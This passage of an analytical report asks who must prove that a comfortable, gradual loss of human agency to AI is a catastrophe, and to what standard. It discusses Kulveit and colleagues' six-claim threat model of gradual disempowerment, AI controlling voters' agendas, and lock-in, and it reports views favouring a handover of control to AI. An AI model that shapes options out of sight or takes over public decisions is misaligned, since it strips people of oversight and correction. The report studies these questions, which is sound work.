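# Burden of proof for the claim that a gradual, painless loss of human agency is a catastrophe

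## What is claimed when a comfortable loss of human control is called a catastrophe?

Gradual disempowerment is a predicted process in which people lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small handovers to artificial intelligence (AI), without anyone seizing power. Some forecasts of it end in poverty or death, while in others people live long, have plenty and feel content but no longer direct their own lives or societies. Several writers call even this comfortable outcome a catastrophe, and some conclude that governments should restrict AI now. This report covers what such an argument must show before anyone should accept it. "Agency" here means people's capacity, individually or together, to form their own aims and to affect what happens by acting on them.

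### The test case

In a hypothetical country some decades from now, people are healthy, rich and satisfied. They choose their own meals, friends and hobbies, and they vote every few years. AI systems make nearly all the important decisions, such as which factories to build, which drugs to develop, how to word laws and what to teach in schools. Ministers sign what the systems draft because the drafts are better than anything the ministers could write.

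The description leaves out whether people could take control back, which matters a great deal. In a recoverable version, they could if they decided to, but they have not. Two other versions involve lock-in, a condition of society that nobody can realistically reverse any more. In a served version, the systems go on giving people what they want. In a drifting version, the systems slowly stop serving them. Perhaps the hospitals get a little less each year, then the farmland goes to other uses. For a generation or so, a person living in the country might have no way of telling which version she was in.

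The word "realistically" matters in that definition. A parliament may have the legal right to switch the systems off, but if the food and water would stop within a week, it would be odd to call the situation recoverable. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could end or cripple civilisation, sets a similar condition. It counts disempowerment as permanent only if people lose meaningful influence and permanently lack realistic means to restore it, so dependence alone and temporary delegation do not qualify. Two quantities distinguish current influence from the risk of permanent loss. H(t), a number between 0 and 1, is how much effective influence people have at time t. Q is the probability that permanent loss does not occur, given some hazardous process such as accumulated delegation, so the probability of permanent loss is 1 − Q. A society could have H close to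 0 today and Q close to 1, which would mean that its people have little influence now but the loss is very likely recoverable.

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that writers on this subject seldom say what people lose. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve those goals reliably. This definition helps identify what people have lost in the other two versions. In the served version, people get nearly everything they wish for, but it is doubtful whether they set any of those goals themselves. Someone who wants exactly what the systems would have delivered anyway is not in control on this definition, even if she is pleased with the result. Chin and colleagues also point out that people can have control at one level and lack it at another. People in the test case control what they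 eat for supper but not where their civilisation is heading.

In the Homeland Security News Wire interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at the American research institute RAND, described how an electorate could go on voting and decide nothing. He and the mathematician Alvin Moon modelled three mechanisms. Institutions can automate people out of a decision, or let AI systems join the group that decides. The third mechanism, agenda control, is the one he finds most subtle. People still cast every vote, but AI has shaped the options before them. Voters do not miss the options that AI left out, because they never hear of them. Boudreaux thinks the change might feel like a relief.

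### From mild despotism to gradual disempowerment

Alexis de Tocqueville described this worry in 1840, when he considered in *Democracy in America* what sort of despotism a democratic nation had to fear. Roman emperors, he wrote, had been violent towards a few people but had left the daily lives of most of their subjects alone. The new despotism would reach everyone while hurting hardly anybody, and would "degrade men without tormenting them". He pictured a government that secures people's pleasures, manages their main concerns and divides up their inheritances, like a parent who never wants the child to grow up. The people would elect this government, leaving their dependence only long enough to choose a master.

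Tocqueville gave two reasons for dreading this. The first is that people who never decide anything lose the power to think, feel and act for themselves, and so fall "below the level of humanity". That would be a loss even under a perfect guardian. He also predicted a harmful consequence, that people who had given up the habit of governing themselves would choose their governors badly.

Tocqueville supports the modern claim less than he seems to, though. He did not expect the arrangement to last. He called a constitution that was free at the top and despotic everywhere else a "short-lived monster", and he thought the nation would soon either build freer institutions or submit to a single ruler. He also held that freedom matters more in small affairs than in great ones, if a person could be sure of having one without the other, because constant subjection in small things breaks the will. The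 people in the test case still control their small affairs, so by his measure they may be better off than the subjects he had in mind.

Many readers get their picture of a comfortable loss of control from Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932). *Brave New World at 75* (Nicol, 2007) retells the plot and the reviews. The World State manufactures people in five castes, trains them from infancy to like their work, and uses soma, a drug without side effects, to dull any unhappiness that remains. At the climax, an outsider, John "the Savage", tells the World Controller Mustapha Mond that he wants poetry, danger, freedom and sin. Mond replies that John is claiming the right to be unhappy, which comes with cancer, typhoid and hunger, and John says he claims them all.

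Many reviewers thought Huxley was worrying about the wrong thing. The critic Granville Hicks asked why anyone would worry about this future when there was war in Asia and starvation everywhere, and the economist Henry Hazlitt remarked that the world had probably never been short of suffering. Bertrand Russell took the question more seriously. Nicol reports that he could at moments make himself think that Huxley's world would be an improvement on ours, but could never make himself feel it. He then decided that the feeling was irrational, at least where it concerned the scientific moulding of people, because parents and preachers had always moulded children, though less effectively.

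Russell's trouble is instructive, but the novel does not isolate the loss of agency. A reader may recoil instead from the castes, the electric shocks given to infants, the drug, or the banishment of serious art. The test case removes these, and it is an open question how much of the revulsion would remain.

*Brave New World Revisited* (Huxley, 1958) shifted the emphasis from rulers to circumstances. Huxley now argued that reward controls behaviour better than punishment does, so the future was more likely to resemble his own imagined world than the terror of George Orwell's *1984*. He blamed "impersonal forces", above all population growth, for pushing everyone in that direction, and said that commercial and political organisations were speeding up the process. His demography has dated, but his idea that a society might slide into comfortable servitude without a tyrant leads directly to the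 present debate.

### The six claims of *Gradual Disempowerment*

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a loss of human control driven by competition, which requires neither a ruler nor AI systems that seek power. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* illustrates this with a story about a hammer factory in which nobody wants to disempower anyone. The owner likes his staff and has known their families for years, but a rival buys robots that make cheaper hammers. Customers want cheap hammers, so the owner must buy the robots too or go out of business.

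The argument of Kulveit and colleagues runs through six claims, which in outline are these:

1. People live within large systems, such as economies and governments, that respond to human action and at present serve human preferences fairly well. Nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep these systems in line in two ways: openly, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought.
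3. If the systems come to need people less, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems depend on one another, so a failure in one can worsen the others.
6. If they drift far enough, people will probably end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes. They might even be unable to keep themselves alive. That would be an existential catastrophe, meaning, roughly, the permanent destruction of most of humanity's long-term potential.

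The new idea in the second claim is implicit influence. It is also the easiest to overlook, because no society has yet had to do without it. Kulveit explained it to CBS News using the example of oil states. A government that needs its citizens' taxes and military service has a reason to look after them. Oil states tend to be authoritarian, he said, because they can do without most of their citizens' taxes. A state whose economy and army ran on AI could be in the same position.

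Five of these claims concern causes. Only the last is a judgement, and it is about the worst outcome. Kulveit and colleagues' view of the comfortable outcome appears later, in their distinction between relative and absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people keep or improve their standard of living but lose their share of influence. In absolute disempowerment, they lose so much influence that they may be unable to meet their basic needs. The served version of the test case is relative disempowerment with lock-in added. The drifting version begins as relative disempowerment and may end as absolute. Neither term specifies whether people could recover, so the recoverable version also counts as relative disempowerment.

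They judge the relative kind differently in the economy and in culture. In the economy, they think it would be an "enormous loss of human potential". In culture, where AI would come to make and shape most of what circulates, they call it "not obviously bad in and of itself". In politics, they allow that people might still vote. The first two verdicts can be reconciled, because owning a small share of the world's resources limits what people could ever go on to do, whereas a person may lose little if AI wrote most of the songs. But then "potential" has to mean more than satisfaction, because the people in the test case are already satisfied. The verdict on the economy assumes that what humanity could have done matters a great deal even if nobody misses it. Anyone who wants to call the comfortable version a catastrophe has to argue for that assumption.

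According to the abstract of the original paper, AI weakens the implicit alignment of social systems with human "interests". In the conference version, *Position*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) wrote "preferences" instead. If alignment is measured by preferences, a future in which people are well served contains no misalignment, since they get what they prefer. It may contain a good deal if alignment is measured by interests, provided that a person has an interest in running her own life whether or not she cares to.

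### Bad in itself, or bad because of what follows

Some people defend the version in which AI serves humans. Teslo (2026) reports in *Handing over humanity* that people in San Francisco's AI circles call it "handover" and that many regard it as one of the better outcomes. One employee of a large AI company told her that he would prefer something else, but that it was better than everyone dying. She also quotes the essayist Scott Alexander, who would let a godlike AI choose humanity's direction once people had satisfied themselves that its aims were fully aligned with theirs. Teslo finds this close to a dystopia. She asks when most of humanity agreed to it and what democracy could mean in such a world.

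A critic of Kulveit's paper goes further in *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, arguing that people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, that well-aligned AI could be better on every count, and that refusing to hand over control might therefore be a grave mistake. The critic compares human decision-making in that future to letting a ten-year-old make the big decisions, which reverses the moral of Tocqueville's image of perpetual childhood. The critic also says that a handover could increase people's effective control. In Chin and colleagues' terms, this is plausible for getting goals but much less clear for setting them.

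People who call the comfortable future bad give two different reasons, often without separating them. The intrinsic reason is that losing agency is bad in itself, even if no suffering ever follows. The instrumental reason is that people could no longer prevent or correct later harm.

The intrinsic case does not depend on a forecast of harm, and would stand even if the AI systems were perfectly kind for ever. Its defenders have to show that agency is worth having apart from anything it brings, and that it is worth enough to outweigh the health and wealth that come with giving it up. They also have to answer Russell, who could find no reason for his own disgust, and say whose agency they mean and over what. The philosopher Sven Nyholm, whose view Chin and colleagues summarise, observes that control over oneself is usually good while control over others, as in slavery, is not. A government's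 power over its citizens and an owner's power over his workers are also human influence, and it is not obvious that every loss of such influence would make the world worse.

The instrumental case does not depend on agency having value in itself. Boudreaux told Homeland Security News Wire that agency is what lets people set and pursue all their other values. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, told CBS News that people lose skills they stop practising, and that nobody is then left who can fix things when they go wrong.

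This case stands or falls on a comparison, which a little notation makes plain. Let d be the probability that the systems at some point stop serving people, H the harm that would follow, and r the share of that harm which people would have averted had they kept control. Let e be the harm that people would have done through their own mistakes by keeping control. The instrumental loss is then roughly

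d × r × H − e

A defender of the instrumental case has to show that this is well above zero, not just that H is enormous. d is tiny if the systems are very reliable, and r is small if people would not have noticed the trouble or could not have stopped it. The critic who compares humans to ten-year-olds is claiming that e is large.

The strength of the two cases also depends on the version. In the drifting version, the instrumental case has the harm it needs, and the intrinsic case adds little. In the recoverable version, the instrumental case is weak because people can step in when things go wrong, provided they notice in time. The served version is the hardest, because the systems by definition go on serving people, so d is zero and there is no later harm to correct. An opponent can fairly object, as a point about risk, that nobody could ever know whether they were in the served version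 or the early years of the drifting one. But an opponent who relies on this objection concedes that the comfort is tolerable if it is real. Calling the served version a catastrophe even when everyone knows it to be secure requires the intrinsic case.

### Burden, standard and what the case must contain

Evidence often cannot settle arguments about the future. Courts have long had rules for deciding cases when the evidence is inconclusive. The side with the burden of proof must make the case, and loses if it does not. The standard of proof is how strong that case must be.

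Suppose a shop is missing money and the police charge a cashier with theft. The prosecutor bears the burden of proof, so the cashier doesn't have to prove anything, and she goes free if the evidence is evenly balanced. The standard is proof beyond reasonable doubt, so a jury that thinks she probably did it, say with 70% confidence, has to acquit. Now suppose the shop sues her for the money. The shop bears the burden, but the usual civil standard is only that the claim is more likely than not, so the shop can win with the same evidence and the same 70% confidence. The civil standard is lower because the consequences for her are less severe.

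The same two questions arise when someone proposes a restriction, by which is meant any legal limit on developing or using a technology, from a duty to disclose up to a ban. Whoever bears the burden, and whatever the standard, a complete case for restricting AI because of a comfortable loss of agency has five things to show:

1. The future is bad enough. It has to be worse than what people would otherwise have had, including the diseases and poverty that AI might have ended.
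2. It is likely enough. A future can be dreadful and still too improbable to legislate against.
3. It would last. If people could reverse it once they disliked it, it is a mistake they can put right, as in the recoverable version.
4. It depends on present choices. The outcome has to be different, or at least less likely, if people act differently now.
5. The restriction would help, at an acceptable cost. A law that slows one country's laboratories while the same systems arrive from elsewhere might buy nothing.

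A case can strongly support some of these and offer nothing on others. Huxley's novel is relevant to the first but adds almost nothing on the rest. The six claims of Kulveit and colleagues bear mainly on likelihood and permanence, and on badness mostly where people end up without what they need.

Each of the five points can be more likely than not even when it is unlikely that all five hold, a problem lawyers know from civil trials where the claimant has to prove several separate points. Suppose the advocate of a restriction shows that each point is 80% likely, and the points are independent. Each one passes a more-likely-than-not standard, but the chance that all five hold is 0.8 to the fifth power, about 33%, which fails it. In practice the five are not independent. Evidence that people quickly lose the skill of governing themselves, for example, would make the loss look both worse and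 more lasting, so the true figure could be a good deal higher. But a critic can fairly ask whether the advocate means to meet the standard on each point or for the argument as a whole.

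## Who has to prove the case, those who would restrict a technology or those who would build it?

An advocate of restriction has to show those five points only if she bears the burden of proof, and she might refuse it. She could reply that a company planning to hand a country's decisions to machines should have to show that people lose nothing of value by it. Because nobody has lived in the test case, the evidence about it is thin, and who bears the burden may decide the dispute before anyone considers the merits.

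### The presumption of liberty

In *The Subjection of Women* (1869), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill set out the ordinary rules for the burden of proof and complained that nobody would apply them to him. A prosecutor has to prove the murder. A historian who believes in the siege of Troy has to produce evidence before anyone need answer him. In practical matters, the burden lies with those who are "against liberty", meaning anyone who wants a restriction, a prohibition or unequal treatment. Mill had explained how to meet that burden ten years earlier, in *On Liberty*. Under his harm principle, society may use force against one of its members only to prevent harm to others, and the person's own good is not reason enough.

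A developer who relies on this rule need not show that his AI is good for anyone. But two passages in *On Liberty* weaken his position. Selling decision-making software to a ministry is trade, and Mill held that trade is a social act because a person who sells to the public affects other people's interests. He thought the case for free trade was strong but rested on grounds other than individual liberty.

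Mill also argued that nobody should be allowed to sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to give up all later use of it. A population that irrevocably hands its decisions to AI does something similar, although nobody beats its members or forces them to work. Its position is in one way worse than the willing slave's, since the people who voted against the handover and everyone born after it never agreed to it. Mill's presumption therefore protects experiments with delegation much better than it protects irrevocable delegation.

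In *Harm to Others* (1984), the American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg made the harm principle exact enough to apply. He held that one person harms another if he sets back her interests and wrongs her by violating her rights. A baker who wins a rival's customers with better bread sets back the rival's interests but doesn't wrong him, so the baker does no harm that the law should prevent.

Feinberg distinguished people's ulterior aims, such as writing a novel or holding high office, from their welfare interests, the minimum that almost anyone needs whatever their aims are. Welfare interests include health, a sufficient income and some freedom from interference, and people in the test case have all of these. A few have lost an ulterior aim, like the woman who hoped to run a ministry and no longer can, but most never had such an aim. Everyone has suffered a setback only if having some say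 over one's society is also a welfare interest. Feinberg allowed that welfare interests do not depend on what a person happens to want, which helps the advocate, but he did not include a political say in his list.

Finding a wrong is harder than finding a setback. In the story of the hammer factory, the rival who buys robots wrongs nobody, and neither do the customers who want cheap hammers. Feinberg called harms of this kind accumulative and illustrated them with pollution. One car's exhaust harms no one, but the exhaust of a million cars does. Once an authority has set a safe total and divided it among drivers, a driver who exceeds his share wrongs his neighbours, but until then no single driver does. Feinberg thought accumulative harms called for licences and quotas rather than a flat prohibition. By the same reasoning, the harm principle could support a limit on how much a ministry or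 an industry may hand over to AI, even though no single handover harms anyone. The advocate of a limit would still have to show that the combined handovers do harm.

Gerald Gaus argued in *The Order of Public Reason* (2011) that a coercive rule is justified only if every member of the public has sufficient reason, by her own standards and after a fair amount of sound thinking, to prefer it to having no rule on the matter. This places a very heavy burden on those who would ban AI research, because even a patient whose disease AI might cure would need a reason to accept the ban, and it is hard to see what that reason would be. A duty on companies to disclose which public decisions their systems make would be easier to justify to her, because it would hardly affect her. Gaus argued elsewhere that the more a law coerces, the more people will find it worse than no law at all.

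Gaus's principle also covers the government in the test case, because its laws coerce people too, no matter who drafted them. Those laws might meet his standard if they are better than anything ministers could write. It is less clear that everyone has reason to accept an arrangement under which no person could ever change them. Gaus's approach puts the burden of proof on those who would restrict a technology, but it would put the same burden on anyone who proposed to make AI government permanent by law.

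### Fear and repugnance as evidence

Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher of technology, reversed the presumption for undertakings with very large effects. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he held that when forecasts of their effects disagree, people should give more weight to the bad forecast than to the good one. He argued that modern technology moves in much larger steps than evolution does, so people may get no chance to correct its mistakes. He also argued that technical developments gather a momentum that the people who started them cannot stop, and that people may gamble with their own fortunes but not with the existence or the essence of humanity. The reference to essence makes his argument relevant to a comfortable loss of agency, because he wanted to preserve genuine human life, which for him included people's capacity to take responsibility. By that standard, humanity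 could count as ruined if it were healthy and well fed but no longer took responsibility for anything.

*Heurystyka strachu* (Franzini Tibaldeo 2015) explains Jonas's idea that fear can teach us what matters, because we recognise it when we see that it is at stake. That seems true of many things, especially health. But fears can conflict, since a person can fear a future without self-government and also fear cancer, a pandemic, or a hostile state that builds the same systems first. Jonas would count only fears about humanity's existence or essence, so his rule helps the advocate only after she has shown that the test case threatens one of these. She would still have to establish how bad that future is.

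The rule also makes it difficult to learn from mistakes. *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, in the Claremont Review of Books, quotes Jonas: "The prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming." He thought it unjust to mock the alarmists later because things had turned out well. That is fair to the alarmists, but if no disaster follows a restriction, a regulator can't tell whether the restriction worked or was never needed.

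Leon Kass, an American physician and bioethicist, appealed to disgust rather than fear when he argued for a ban on human cloning in *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (1998). He conceded that "revulsion is not an argument" and that people now calmly accept things that once repelled them. But he thought that in crucial cases repugnance expresses a wisdom that reason cannot fully put into words. No argument, he held, fully captures the horror of incest or cannibalism, yet people don't distrust the horror for that reason. He therefore took widespread repugnance as prima facie evidence of a violation, and placed the burden of argument entirely on those who would dismiss it as timidity or superstition. He warned that cloning leads, at best, to *Brave New World*. McConnell and Kennett (2016), in *Reasons, Reflection, and Repugnance*, presume that he would extend this view to a range of technologies for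 enhancing people.

Mill had met the same appeal to feeling from defenders of men's authority over women. He noticed that people hold a belief rooted in feeling more firmly as the arguments for it fail, because they conclude that the feeling must have some deeper ground. Yet he accepted, for the sake of argument, a burden much like the one Kass imposes. He agreed to treat custom and general feeling as conclusive against him unless he could show that they came from something other than their soundness. He thought this was the easy part of his case, because men's rule had begun as brute strength and no society had tried an alternative and compared the results.

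A critic can try the same with repugnance at new technology. BioEdge summarises a reply to Kass in which the Finnish scholar Jussi Niemelä argues that disgust evolved to protect people from dangerous food and germs, and that cloning disturbs them because it breaks their intuitive picture of how living things behave. This explains unease about clones better than unease about software that drafts laws, which has no body to disgust anyone. Unease about AI government more plausibly comes from long experience of human rulers whom nobody could remove and who mostly served themselves. If so, it is evidence about the danger of later abuse rather than superstition. It supports the instrumental case but is little help in judging whether a perfectly reliable guardian would also be bad.

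Kass's premise is even weaker in the test case, because his argument requires widespread repugnance. The people Teslo interviewed in San Francisco regard a handover as one of the better outcomes, and Boudreaux expects that losing control might feel like relief. A change that arrives as a long series of small conveniences may never repel anyone. Without widespread repugnance, Kass's rule doesn't shift the burden of proof, even if the loss is real.

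### Precaution, and what it costs

The precautionary principle is public policy's version of Jonas's rule. The Swedish philosopher Per Sandin counted nineteen formulations of it. The weak form appears in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the United Nations' Earth Summit in 1992. Under it, where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm. This removes one excuse for government inaction, but the burden of proof stays with advocates of a measure, who still have to make a case for it, though not a certain one.

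The strong form of the precautionary principle moves the burden of proof to those who would build a technology. Scientists, lawyers and activists who met at Wingspread in Wisconsin in 1998 declared that whoever proposes an activity that threatens health or the environment should have to prove it safe, and they dropped the condition that the damage be serious. Applied to AI, such a rule would keep a system out of government until its maker had shown that it would not erode human agency. Probably no one could show this, and the makers of the printing press or the limited company probably could not have either.

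Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, accepts the weak form but thinks the strong form is incoherent. He argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that restrictions carry risks too. If a regulator keeps a drug off the market until its safety is proven, some patients die because they can't get it, and a country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. A regulator who had to block everything that threatens harm would therefore have to block both the regulation and the decision not to regulate. In the test case, the hospitals have cures that people today lack. A restriction that delayed those cures would threaten health, so an advocate who relies on the strong form would have to prove the restriction safe.

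Max More, a philosopher who founded a group devoted to extending human capacities through technology, went further with his proactionary principle. In the version he published in the mid-2000s, he argued that people's freedom to innovate is so valuable that those who propose restrictions bear the burden of proof. They have to count the opportunities a restriction forecloses as fully as the harms it prevents. More put immediate threats before distant ones and likelier threats before less likely ones, which weakens the case for restrictions meant to prevent a loss of agency decades away. But he also ranked irreversible effects above temporary ones, so a well-supported forecast that the loss would be irreversible would carry extra weight even under his principle.

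One way around the problem Sunstein raises is to put the burden of proof on builders only when wrongly allowing a technology would be far worse than wrongly restricting it. Napier makes a similar argument about killing in *Uncertain Bioethics* (2020). He says people should not act on the belief that a killing is permissible if there is reason to distrust how they formed that belief, their grounds for it are too weak given how bad a mistake would be, and they cannot answer the disagreement of equally competent people. For the acts he discusses, such as euthanasia, he thinks nearly all the serious harm would come from wrongly permitting them.

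The possible harms are less lopsided with AI. If a society wrongly forbids a useful system, the people whom the system would have saved are lost for good, but the society can still lift the restriction and resume the research. It can't resume governing itself after wrongly permitting an irrevocable handover. Comparing the harms of the two errors therefore shifts the burden to the builder when the handover would be permanent, and someone first has to show that permanence is a serious possibility.

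### Is today's amount of human control the right amount?

Sunstein suspected that many supporters of precaution see only the losses from change because they judge it against the present. *The Reversal Test* (2006), by the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, offers a check for such status quo bias, which it defines as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. One study it cites asked Californian electricity customers to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. Of the customers with reliable service, 60% preferred what they had, and about 6% wanted the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group was getting. Of the customers with unreliable service, 58% preferred what they had, and about 6% wanted the reliable service.

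Bostrom and Ord's check, the reversal test, applies to any quantity that can go up or down, and runs as follows:

1. Someone says that changing the quantity in one direction would have bad consequences overall.
2. Ask her about a change in the opposite direction.
3. If she says that this would be bad too, she is claiming that the present value is a local optimum, a point from which a small move either way makes things worse.
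4. Few values of a quantity are local optima, so it would be a coincidence if the present one were. She has to explain why it is.
5. If she can't, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

Their main example is intelligence. Many people think it would be bad to make everyone cleverer, but hardly any of them think it would be good to make everyone a bit duller. People sometimes have a good reason to oppose change in both directions. Making everyone four inches taller might bring no benefit, and people would have to replace their clothes, vehicles and buildings, so the expense is reason enough to leave height alone.

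Bostrom and Ord do not apply the test to human control over AI, but doing so is easy. Suppose, for illustration, that people make 90% of a society's consequential decisions now and would make 2% in the test case. A critic of delegation says that a fall to 80% would be bad. Under the test, she must also judge a rise to 100%. Pilots would then fly every minute of every flight by hand, and clerks would check each card payment that software now screens for fraud.

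If she welcomes the rise, she passes the test, but she has to accept worse flying and more fraud. Bostrom and Ord say the philosopher Michael Sandel also passes, because he objects to parents gaining more control over their children's traits and seems to think they have too much already. If she thinks the rise would be bad as well, she has to explain what is special about 90%.

One explanation is that institutions developed with people inside them and work because governments and firms need those people. Bostrom and Ord consider a similar argument in biology, that a trait may be at its best value because evolution put it there. They accept it only if the trait's surroundings have not changed. AI changes the surroundings of every institution, so the argument only weakly supports any particular figure.

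A better explanation is that mistakes in one direction are harder to repair. A society that raises human agency to 100% can lower it again whenever it likes, but one that lets it fall to 80% may be unable to restore it if people have lost the skills and bargaining power they would need. The critic can believe this without believing that 90% is ideal. Bostrom and Ord would accept her argument if the expected losses from the change exceed the expected gains. They would add that uncertainty alone proves nothing, since an unknown future may also turn out better than anyone foresaw.

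Bostrom and Ord concede in a footnote that the test gives a less definite verdict on very large changes, because a wide interval can contain an optimum without much coincidence. A critic might grant that humans should ideally make 60% of decisions and still hold that 2% is far worse than 90%. The test therefore challenges someone who opposes every further delegation much more than someone who opposes only the end point. Clarke (2016) argues that Bostrom and Ord missed a way of meeting the burden and that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than they recognise.

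They also offer a double reversal test, which they consider harder to evade. In it, a chemical enters the water supply and will slightly damage everyone's brain. Scientists have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to cancel the damage, and surely people should take it. Years later the chemical is about to disappear. People will then become cleverer than they ever were, unless someone deliberately poisons the water to keep them as they are, which would be absurd. But then the higher intelligence must be good, and taking the therapy would have been good even without the chemical.

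The same steps give a less clear result for delegation. Suppose a fault in the world's computers is slowly disabling the software that already balances power grids and screens payments. People are left with many more decisions that they are bad at, so they bring in new AI systems that take over just enough to hold the human share of decisions at 90%. Later the fault clears, the old software recovers, and the human share will drop to 80% unless people switch the new systems off. Switching them off doesn't seem absurd in the way that poisoning the water would be. A pilot who turns off the autopilot now and then accepts slightly rougher flying to keep in practice, and a society could sensibly do the same.

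The answer is clearer in the other direction. If a bad habit of deferring to machines were spreading, people might respond with training that made citizens better at public decisions. If the habit then died out, hardly anyone would want to reverse the improvement. This suggests that a greater capacity for self-government would be good. It doesn't follow that people should use that capacity to make every decision, and much of the dispute about AI concerns the difference between having the capacity and always using it.

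Bostrom and Ord point out that "status quo" can mean the present level of a quantity or the state that results if nobody intervenes. For human control, the two now differ. Someone who wants to keep human control at today's level is defending the first, and someone who wants to let companies go on automating is defending the second, so either could be biased. The tests concern only consequences, so they do not address the claim that people have a right to govern themselves, however well or badly they do it.

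### How a court divided the burden

The European Union's Court of First Instance had to decide who bore the burden of proof in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (case T-13/99, judgment of 11 September 2002). Farmers had for years mixed low doses of antibiotics into feed to make their animals grow faster. Scientists feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass the resistance on to people, so that related drugs would stop working for them. In December 1998 the Council, made up of national ministers, withdrew permission for four of these additives, including virginiamycin, which only Pfizer produced.

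*The Precautionary Principle* (Segnana, 2002) describes the limited evidence EU ministers had when they considered banning virginiamycin, an antibiotic used in animal feed. Denmark had already banned it domestically, but the Danish laboratory acknowledged that there was no acute threat, since Danish doctors were not yet using that class of antibiotic. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition concluded that the additive posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark and that the Danish data did not justify a ban. Denmark then submitted an experiment on live rats as new evidence that resistance could transfer, but the committee replied that it added nothing new. The Council banned the additive anyway, and Pfizer sued.

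The Court upheld the ban. The institutions could act without proving that the risk was real or how serious it was, and without waiting for more research or for patients to fall ill. But they could not act on a purely hypothetical risk, founded on "mere conjecture which has not been scientifically verified". They needed a scientific assessment, as thorough as the circumstances allowed, with enough evidence to indicate a risk. They also could not aim at zero risk, according to the Court's press release, reproduced in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002). Segnana reports that if they departed from their own committee's opinion, they had to give reasons of at least the same scientific level.

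Once the institutions had done this much, the burden of proof effectively fell on Pfizer. The judges would not choose between rival scientific opinions, and would overturn the decision only for a manifest error. Pfizer argued that doctors in Denmark were treating the relevant infections successfully, that new antibiotics could deal with any resistance, and that the resistant bacteria infected only patients with weak immune systems. These arguments were not enough to overturn the decision. The Court gave weight to antibiotic resistance being "virtually irreversible", and it left politicians to decide how much risk society should accept.

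This is an attractive model for AI. The advocate of a restriction would need evidence of a mechanism, and a company would then have to show that the advocate had plainly misread that evidence. The six claims of Kulveit and colleagues, and their comparison to oil states, seem stronger than conjecture but much weaker than the studies the Court relied on. The equivalent of the rat experiment would be data on whether members of organisations that hand decisions to AI lose influence, and whether they can get it back.

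However, the model fits the test case badly in two respects. Everyone in the Pfizer litigation agreed that untreatable infections are bad, and the parties disagreed about facts that scientists could investigate further. In the test case, whether the outcome is bad is itself disputed, and no experiment will show whether contented people who decide nothing have lost something that matters. On the Court's approach, that would be a political judgement, which at least leaves it to people who still have the power to make it.

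The Court was also protecting health. In 1999 its president refused to suspend the ban while the case went on, ruling that economic interests could not outweigh public health (Court of First Instance, 1999). In a dispute about AI, the developer may be the one who appeals to health, because its systems find drugs. A judge who gave health the same priority might then rule for the developer.

### Different burdens for different restrictions

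Mill, Gaus and More place the burden of proof on those who would restrict a technology, and the arguments for precaution do not remove it entirely. The strong precautionary principle would remove it, but Sunstein's objection defeats that principle as a general rule. Kass's argument fails here because there is no widespread repugnance to support it. Jonas's argument, combined with the harm a mistake could do, shifts the burden to the builder only when an outcome would damage humanity as a whole and could not be undone. The reversal test puts the burden on anyone who claims that today's level of human control is best, so an advocate of restriction can avoid that burden by objecting instead to the end point and to irreversible steps.

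These arguments conflict much less if nobody insists on a single burden for every measure. Restrictions differ in how much they coerce people and in how easily a government can withdraw them, and both differences affect what a mistake would cost. A reasonable division would look like this:

| Measure | Who has to make the case | What they have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to disclose which decisions AI makes | The advocate, lightly | A plausible way in which people could lose influence |
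| Licence, quota or pause that expires unless renewed | The advocate first, then the builder | Evidence of a mechanism, as in *Pfizer*; then a plain error in that evidence |
| Permanent ban on a technology | The advocate | All five points, including that milder measures would fail |
| Handover of public authority that nobody could revoke | The builder | That people could still take the authority back, or that losing it for good is acceptable |

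The burden for disclosure should also be light because companies know which decisions their systems make and outsiders mostly don't. Courts often expect a party to produce evidence that only it holds. Without disclosure, an advocate could fail to prove a loss of influence only because the companies had kept the records to themselves.

The last row applies to far less than the strong precautionary principle does, though someone might object that it brings that principle back. A hospital that uses AI to read scans can stop using it, so the AI's supplier would have nothing special to prove. The row covers steps such as a law that forbids parliament to overrule an AI system, or the closure of the last organisation that could run a power grid without one. It can't easily cover a gradual loss of agency, in which each step is reversible when someone takes it but the sum of the steps is not. The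 builder of any one system can then truthfully say that his step is harmless, so the burden returns to the advocate, who has to give evidence about the combined effect, as Feinberg's reasoning on pollution requires.

The lighter burden in the row for temporary measures also depends on the measures being temporary in practice. The Council presented its ban on the four antibiotics as an interim measure that it could reconsider after further investigation. Instead, the EU banned all antibiotic growth promoters from 2006. The later evidence may well have justified that, but advocates who face a lighter burden because a restriction will expire should have to make the case again when it does.

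## How probable and how bad must the outcome be to justify a restriction?

Whoever bears the burden of proof needs to know how strong the case has to be. Courts demand more evidence for a criminal conviction than for a debt because the mistakes have different consequences. In 1968 the American legal scholar John Kaplan expressed this idea as a formula. The same reasoning gives a standard of proof for restricting AI, which varies with the restriction.

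### What the two mistakes cost

A jury can convict an innocent person or acquit a guilty one. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13* (2012), a course handout on Kaplan's article, sets out how he weighed these mistakes. Let Di be the badness of convicting an innocent person, Dg the badness of acquitting a guilty one, and P the probability of guilt. A conviction then has an expected cost of (1 − P) × Di, and an acquittal has an expected cost of P × Dg. The jury should convict if acquitting would cost more:

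P × Dg > (1 − P) × Di

which rearranges to

P > 1 / (1 + Dg/Di)

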